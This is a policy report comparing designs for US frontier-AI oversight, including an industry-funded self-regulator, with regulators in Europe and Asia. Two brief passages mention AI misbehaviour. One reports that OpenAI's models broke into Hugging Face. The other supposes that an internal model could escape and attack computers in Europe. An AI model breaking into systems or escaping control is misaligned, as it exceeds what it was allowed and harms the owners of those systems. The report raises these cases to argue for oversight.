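David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was pushing a weaker alternative modeled on the Motion Picture Association, whose members created the American film rating system. AI companies would voluntarily label their models, much as studios rate films. Sacks compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would wait in line, according to 张's article *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* on a Chinese financial news site.

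A film rating warns parents but doesn't stop a studio from releasing the film. Ratings have some force because most cinemas agree to enforce them. An AI rating might work similarly if cloud companies refused to run models that had no rating or a bad one. But several of the largest cloud companies also build models or invest in companies that do.

The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that officials had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body by late August, but that progress then stopped. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*, described the proposed organization as a public-private body that would supervise model releases. On September 4, both the FINRA model and the film-rating model were still under consideration. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's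 two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, observed that the White House was by then debating only how much self-regulation to have.

The arrangements Trump announced that autumn were looser than the Bessent plan. Neither his accord with technology executives nor the Super Intelligence Force is a private regulator with binding rules and a public supervisor. Congress could still revive the FINRA idea, and only Congress could make it compulsory.

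### Thomas's design

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, has published the most detailed plan for an industry-funded body. Every developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Foreign companies would have to follow its rules but couldn't vote on them.

A board would approve the rules and decide disputes. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would similarly have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would own a seat. Each new governor would need majority support from both groups. The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a governor.

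Requiring support from both groups gives developers more power than the independent majority suggests. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, three industry governors could block any new independent member. If three independent governors' terms ended and industry blocked every replacement, industry would have a majority of five to four. Congress could prevent this by letting governors stay until someone replaced them, or by letting the supervisor fill a seat that had been empty for several months.

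The technical staff would draft rules, and separate enforcement staff would examine developers and test their models, including models for internal use only. Because the board might do too little, the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the board failed to produce a good enough one. Thomas expects developers to prefer drafting the rules themselves, which gives them a reason to act.

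The supervisor could also punish developers directly. The private body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and suspending released models to the supervisor. A developer that disagreed with a finding would first try to settle. If that failed, there would be a formal decision, which the developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

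Four stages of decision and appeal could take a long time. The right to appeal slowed Ofcom even though companies could appeal its decisions straight to a tribunal. Legislators would have to decide whether an AI developer could keep offering a model during an appeal. If so, a company with a dangerous but profitable model would have a reason to use every stage.

### Who pays, and who benefits

Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power. The companies would pass the cost on to their customers, including people who run foreign models on American computers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum charge as a share of spending on computing.

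A hypothetical example shows why this is attractive. If companies spent $300 billion a year on the computing covered by the charge, a rate of 0.1 percent would raise $300 million, thirty times CAISI's budget. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for only ten.

A compulsory charge also gives developers less influence than voluntary fees, because no company could threaten to stop paying. But it wouldn't make the funding as independent of the industry as Thomas suggests. Google and Amazon both sell computing power, but Google also builds frontier models and Amazon invests in Anthropic. Some of the companies collecting the charge would therefore be among those with the most to gain from a lenient regulator.

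Critics worry that the hope of a future job in the industry influences regulators. High pay might weaken that hope, since an engineer earning $1 million at the private body wouldn't need to join a developer to become rich. However, Thomas would also borrow employees from developers to help draft rules. They would know the technology well, but they would expect to return to their employers afterwards.

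Thomas argues that developers will want the body to examine their rivals closely, but the history of auditing gives reason to doubt this. Before 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave a passing review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. A firm may review its rivals leniently if it expects them to review it in turn. The AI body would have its own examiners, which is better than mutual review, but its members would still share an interest in tests they could all pass.

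Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues from the history of financial crises that self-regulation can have a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. He wrote *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026) after both White House options had turned out to be industry-run.

### A supervisor that can do the work

Thomas rejects the SEC as supervisor because it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The SEC could check whether the private body had followed its procedures, but it couldn't tell whether a test was any good. It would have to ask CAISI or the NSA, which might then become the real supervisors without being accountable for the decision.

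He would split CAISI instead. The staff who test American frontier models would become a supervising agency within the Commerce Department, separate from NIST. The staff who develop standards and study foreign models would stay at NIST.

The main attraction of a private body is that it can hire experts whom the government can't afford, but the government would still need experts to supervise it. Unless the supervisor can write competent safety rules itself, it can't credibly threaten to replace the private body's bad ones. Thomas also gives the supervisor some of the hardest work, including rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The supervisor would test some of these models at public expense and keep a register of the ones companies may use. An agency with $10 million a year couldn't do much of this work.

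Classified findings would also cause trouble, mainly for the body's board. Private employees can hold security clearances, as many at defense contractors do, so the body's testers could handle secrets if the government approved them and their offices. But if a developer appealed a finding that its model could help design a pathogen, industry governors who heard the case might learn a dangerous secret about a competitor's product. Leaving the decision to the independent governors would probably be safer, but the statute would have to allow it. Government laboratories would also have to keep running the most sensitive nuclear tests themselves.

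Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency most of the same advantages, including industry funding, higher pay and faster procedures. He doubts it ever would, because Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million. He is probably right about the salary. But bank regulators already have their own pay scales and funding, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI special hiring powers and fees from industry. Congress could therefore give an agency some of these advantages without handing rulemaking to a private board.

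### Can Congress give this power to a private body?

Under the Constitution, Congress can give a private group regulatory power only if the group remains subordinate to a public body. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld another coal law that let producers propose prices but left the decision to a government commission.

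It is still unclear how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing, overseen by the FTC. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking process but held that the authority had too much independent power to enforce the rules. Two other appeals courts upheld the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

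In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm from the industry before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that ordered a company to withdraw its model might face the same objection. Thomas's plan largely avoids this by leaving suspensions to the supervisor, but the government would still need people who could make that decision quickly.

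Thomas's plan also requires the supervisor to approve every rule and lets it edit them. This helps with the delegation problem but weakens the body's independence, which he considers one of its main advantages. The president can dismiss the supervisor's leaders, who could rewrite the rules to suit the White House. Thomas would limit edits to certain subjects, require reasons for them and let courts review them. A judge might accept those limits or decide that they leave the private body with too much power.

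Appointments create a similar difficulty. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB's members as government officers because the SEC appointed them and they exercised government power. It struck down part of their protection from dismissal. If the government chose the AI body's board, the president might be able to control it. Letting developers help choose the board, as Thomas proposes, would make it harder for a president to control but easier to attack as an exercise of private power. He also suggests naming the first independent governors in the statute, which might make the body look more like part of the government.

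The legally safest version would give the private body less to decide. Hundt's E-Rate program works this way, with a nonprofit that collects the money and makes projections while the FCC sets the policy. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), partly because the nonprofit only advised the FCC on the size of the charge. A similar AI body could hire expensive engineers, test models and recommend rules, and a public agency would adopt the rules and decide whether to stop a release. Developers would lose some of the influence that makes the FINRA model attractive to them, and Congress would still have to choose and pay for the agency.

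## Where have other governments put AI oversight?

Governments outside the United States have tried most of the options open to Congress. The European Union put frontier AI under an office in its executive, Germany gave most AI oversight to its telecom regulator, Spain created a new agency, and Britain built a strong testing institute with no legal powers. Few of these governments have a frontier developer in their territory, so most were mainly deciding who would oversee how AI is used.

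| Government | Binding power over frontier developers | Testing or advice | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | The European Commission, through its AI Office | A panel of 60 independent experts | 145 in the AI Office, 38 of them on AI safety |
| Germany | None of its own; its regulators cover uses | Its telecom regulator advises other agencies | 43 planned posts at the telecom regulator |
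| Spain | None of its own; its AI agency covers uses | The same agency, which plans a safety institute | 41 planned |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff |
| India | None specific to frontier AI | A safety institute | Spread across research institutions |
| Brazil | Proposed in a bill | The data protection authority | About 200 new posts planned there |
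| South Korea | The science ministry, with small fines | AI Safety Institute | About 30 planned at the institute |

The staff figures date from 2024 to 2026, and an agency may not have filled all its planned posts.

### Brussels and the frontier models

The European Commission set up the AI Office on January 24, 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), about six months before the AI Act entered into force. The office belongs to a Commission department and has no separate legal identity, so the Commission takes formal decisions such as fining a developer. Only the Commission can enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, while member states' authorities oversee most uses of AI.

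The boundary between the AI Office and national regulators depends partly on who built the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office enforces the rules on transparency and banned practices when one company supplies both an AI system and its underlying model. National authorities handle most other systems. If a company replaced the model in its chatbot with a rival's, the chatbot could move from the AI Office to a national regulator without its customers noticing. Broadband moved between the FCC and the FTC in a similar way, although an agency's reclassification caused those moves rather than a company's decision.

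Developers had to follow the rules on models from August 2025, but for the first year the office could only discuss compliance with them. That year, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but the EU could not have demanded it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to require documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

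The office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24. These were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

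Critics want the EU to do more than request information. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An open letter that Uuk describes urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and orders to withdraw models. It also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those declarations.

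The EU's AI Office has few staff to enforce the AI Act. In July, a Commission official said that 38 of the office's 145 staff worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people to enforce the act, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the total would be 110, well short of the 160 that Christoph cites as a target for 2030.

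The office's position inside the Commission also exposes it to political pressure. Soares reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a big price. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so when it decides whether to fine OpenAI, it has to consider what Washington might do to European exporters. An American regulator wouldn't have that problem, but it would face much heavier lobbying from domestic companies.

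### Why the EU centralized AI but not telecoms

The Commission once tried to gain similar influence over telephone companies and largely failed. It thought national telecom regulators applied the EU's common rules inconsistently. In November 2007 Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible for telecoms, proposed a European Electronic Communications Market Authority. It would have advised the Commission, which wanted a veto over the remedies that national regulators imposed on dominant companies.

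National regulators already cooperated through an advisory group and didn't want a stronger body above them. Many governments sided with them, and the European Parliament also rejected the Commission's design. After two years of negotiation, the EU instead created the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), whose board is made up of the heads of the national regulators. The Commission and the regulators must take "utmost account" of BEREC's opinions, but BEREC can't overrule anyone. The Commission didn't get the new veto it wanted. The only part of the new structure with its own legal personality was a small support office in Riga.

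AI oversight was easier to centralize, probably because no national agency was already supervising general-purpose models when the EU negotiated the AI Act in 2023, so agencies had little authority to lose. France, Germany and Italy did resist strict rules on these models late in the negotiations, but mainly because they feared burdening European developers. The EU also had other reasons to centralize. Only a few companies build such models, and the EU's privacy law had left Ireland's regulator responsible for many of the largest technology companies, which led to years of complaints about slow enforcement.

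The United States is in a similar position, but that may not last. No federal agency has established jurisdiction over frontier AI, while New York's new office takes up its powers in January 2027. If Congress waits several years, it may face state regulators with experienced staff and open cases. Those regulators would have more to lose from preemption and a better argument for keeping their role.

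### Germany gives AI to the network regulator

The AI Act required every member state to name its national authorities by August 2, 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai.

Germany was among the countries that missed the AI Act's deadline for naming regulators. Its law took effect on July 29, 2026, almost a year late, and gave the job to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulated telecoms and other networks. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes its new duties as enforcing the AI Act wherever no other regulator is responsible, receiving complaints, coordinating the other authorities, and running a test environment where small companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

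The German government considered a single authority for all AI systems but rejected it mainly because setting one up would take too long to meet the EU's deadline, according to its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The bill reached parliament in March 2026, seven months after that deadline. Time was a weak argument by then, though a wholly new body would presumably have been even later.

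The bill gives better reasons for not handing part of the job to the federal data protection commissioner. The AI Act requires independent oversight of sensitive uses such as police and border systems, and data protection authorities are already independent. But the government expected two agencies to dispute who was responsible for what and to interpret the same law differently. Data protection authorities also had no experience of regulating products, and the two agencies would have competed for the few AI specialists available. Nearly all of these objections apply to an American plan that divides frontier AI among several agencies, especially the competition for specialists.

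Germany rejected a split between two agencies and created an independent chamber inside one. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the chamber three members, the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, who may not take instructions when they supervise the sensitive AI systems it covers. For much of their other AI work, the same people answer to the digital ministry. It is hard to judge whether they can switch between the two roles until the chamber has decided a difficult case.

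The new law also has a clause that favours the finance ministry. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax or customs office is using AI illegally to administer taxes, it needs the ministry's agreement before it can enforce the rules. It may set the ministry a deadline, but if the ministry hasn't agreed by then, the case passes to the ministry. This goes further than Gersen's "Mother-May-I", because a ministry that refuses also takes over the case, even though it is responsible for the offices under suspicion.

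Other regulators kept their existing fields. Germany's financial supervisor handles AI in banking and insurance, and product safety authorities, many of them run by the states, handle AI in products such as machinery. In March 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents the states in parliament, asked to remove the product authorities' role and give more of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*. The final law left the product authorities in charge.

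Cost may explain why the German states tried to give power away, which state governments don't usually do. The government's bill put the yearly cost to public authorities at about €49 million, of which the states would bear two-thirds. The states' attempt would also fit James Q. Wilson's theory that agencies avoid unfamiliar tasks, though the Bundesrat may simply have wanted consistent decisions.

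The bill provided for 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and about €13.5 million in its first year. That is more than CAISI's whole budget, even though the German agency has no authority over frontier models as such. An existing regulator can also start work before its law takes effect, as the Bundesnetzagentur did with its online help service for companies. Germany's late start is poor evidence against using established agencies, because the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 and an election interrupted the legislation.

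### Spain's early start

Spain decided much sooner, authorizing the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in a budget law of December 2021. The government approved the agency's statute in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) describes it as a state agency with its own legal personality, assets and management. AESIA can inspect and punish companies, but agencies of this type can't write regulations.

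The plan's comparison of alternatives covers only legal forms, such as a state agency and a state-owned company. It doesn't address whether Spain's data protection agency, or the competition authority that also regulates telecoms, could have done the job. Its main reasons for a new body are flexible management and the need to spend European recovery money quickly.

AESIA's tasks could also conflict, because it promotes AI, advises companies, runs test environments and punishes violations. The plan also gives it a certification centre for high-risk AI systems, so one part of the agency might have to penalize a company over a system that another part approved. The centre is supposed to work independently. The agency's president is the government's secretary of state for digitalization and AI, whose department also promotes the industry.

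AESIA has been slow to hire. The plan called for 23 people in the first year and 41 from 2024 onwards, with incentives to move to A Coruña, a city in Spain's far northwest. On March 25, 2025, AESIA opened a competition for 19 permanent staff, nearly half the planned total. AESIA's *Valoración definitiva de méritos fase de concurso y convocatoria de entrevistas* (2026) shows that the agency was still calling candidates to interviews 14 months later. It named the successful candidates on July 1, 2026, in its *Relación de personas aspirantes adjudicatarias de plaza* (2026). An American agency that took 15 months to fill a post would lose most good AI engineers to companies that can make an offer within weeks.

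AESIA has been able to fine companies up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). But Spain has been slow to pass the national law that would fill in the details. The government's summary, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), lists supervisory authorities and a penalty system among the bill's subjects. The lower house sent the bill to a committee only in June 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

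Spain had an agency years before Germany chose one, but Germany put its national law in place first. Neither country's record settles whether a new agency is better. Both mainly regulate how AI is used, so they provide little evidence about who could test a frontier model. Congress can learn most from their experience with hiring rules and from how long an agency can wait for the laws it needs.

### Britain's testers without powers

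The United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models before and after release. It has no statutory right to access models, and it can't fine a developer or stop a release.

The institute is nevertheless arguably the strongest government testing body. It has far more money than CAISI and has hired researchers from leading AI companies and universities, partly by paying more than ordinary civil service salaries. It has found vulnerabilities in American companies' models, which suggests that a testing body can become useful through money and skill alone, at least while developers want its help.

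The institute has depended on developers' cooperation for access to their models. Leading developers agreed to government testing at a summit in November 2023, but in the following months several released important models before the institute had examined them. A developer with a bad result to hide would have the most reason to refuse a test, and the public would most need the test in that case.

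The UK government promised in July 2024 to place legal requirements on the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Ministers can now bring more generative AI services under the Online Safety Act, but that power doesn't give the AI Security Institute any authority over developers.

Existing regulators handle other uses. Ofcom, the competition authority and the data protection regulator formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined the next year. The forum has a small staff and can't make decisions for its members. It exists to help them share expertise and avoid giving companies contradictory instructions. From April 2024 it ran a one-year pilot in which a company could ask all the members a question about a new product and get one informal answer.

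In December 2021, a House of Lords committee welcomed the forum's cooperation but thought a voluntary arrangement was too weak. It recommended a legal duty to cooperate, a statutory basis for the forum and an independent chair. The government declined to put the forum on a statutory footing. The inquiry relied mostly on testimony about a forum less than 18 months old, so it couldn't show how much harm better coordination would prevent. There is still little public evidence on whether the forum has closed any enforcement gap.

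The forum could be a useful model for American regulators of medical devices, banks and consumer products, who all deal with the same AI systems. It would help much less with frontier oversight. None of its four members has authority over a model before somebody uses it, so even if they coordinate well, they have nobody to send to the developer.

### India's telecom regulator asks for a new authority

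In 2019, India's telecom department asked the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for advice on using AI and big data in telecoms. TRAI replied in July 2023 and recommended creating an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to write rules for AI in every sector, with stricter requirements for riskier uses.

TRAI argued that AI crosses the boundaries between industries, so separate rules for each would be inconsistent. It had spent years in court over its own jurisdiction and had good reason to worry about unclear boundaries. It may also have hoped for an important role in the new system, but it recommended a separate authority, which an agency interested only in expanding would be unlikely to do.

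The government took another course in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which said India didn't need a separate AI law at that point. The guidelines left existing regulators in charge of their own sectors and proposed a coordinating group of government bodies, with technical advice from a new AI Safety Institute. TRAI could only make recommendations, as with licences in the 1990s, and the ministry responsible for AI was free to decide differently.

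India's example is weak evidence against a new American agency, because its government was trying to encourage AI adoption and a young domestic industry rather than deciding how to supervise companies that already build the world's most capable models.

### Brazil chooses between data and telecoms

In Brazil, the telecom regulator, Anatel, wanted to oversee AI. Its president argued that it had experienced enforcement staff and offices across the country, while the data protection authority, the ANPD, had begun work only in 2020 and was far smaller. Those were serious advantages, because Anatel could have started enforcing a law without building an organization first.

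Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would have the ANPD, the country's data protection authority, coordinate a system of regulators and oversee AI in any field without its own regulator. Anatel, the telecom regulator, and other sector regulators would keep authority over AI in their own industries, much as in Germany. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

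The ANPD had already shown that it would act against a large AI developer. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models, and it lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object. But the order rested on privacy law, so it is much better evidence that the ANPD can regulate data than that it could judge whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

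The government began to fix the ANPD's lack of staff in September 2025, after Brazil's Congress had passed a law to protect children online. It turned the authority into a full regulatory agency and planned about 200 new posts. Under that law, the ANPD takes the main enforcement decisions and Anatel sends internet providers the orders to block a service, so each agency does work it already knows how to do. The US Congress could divide frontier AI work similarly by having a more technical agency decide on restrictions and BIS carry them out.

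### South Korea puts AI under its science ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The science and ICT ministry is in charge, although the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) had also wanted a role. In 2024 the KCC planned its own law to protect users of AI services, and in February 2025 it published guidelines on generative AI. But disputes over broadcasting left it badly placed to compete for authority over AI, regardless of its staff's abilities, and led to its abolition later that year.

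South Korea requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce safety risks, manage incidents and report to the ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The ministry can investigate a developer and order it to correct a violation, so it formally has binding power over American frontier companies.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is tiny compared with the EU's, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute, studies and tests models but does not enforce the law.

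South Korea's system is the closest foreign parallel to the plans for a regulator in the US Commerce Department. One ministry funds AI research, promotes Korean AI companies and enforces the safety rules, and the law combines promotion and regulation. The small fines and the grace period could reflect the conflict between those roles. They could equally reflect South Korea's bargaining position, because a country with a modest market has to worry that foreign developers will withhold their models. It will take several years of enforcement to tell which explanation is right.

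### What only the home government can do

Foreign regulators influence American developers mainly by controlling access to their own markets. The EU has hundreds of millions of potential customers, so a threat to exclude a model is serious, and a fine based on worldwide revenue can be very large. Still, a developer can keep a model out of Europe or release it there months later, as developers have already done with several AI products.

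The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly when a company puts a model on the EU market. If a developer in California uses its strongest model only for its own research, the AI Office may have little or no authority over it. The model could still be stolen, or escape and attack computers in Europe. If Congress gave them the power, American officials could enter the laboratory, interview staff and inspect computers. An AI Office official in Europe would normally have to request documents instead.

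A developer's home government can also cut off access to a model in other countries. When the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, European customers lost access even though no European regulator had found anything wrong. If the US government had instead left a dangerous model running, the EU could have restricted it in Europe but not in the United States.
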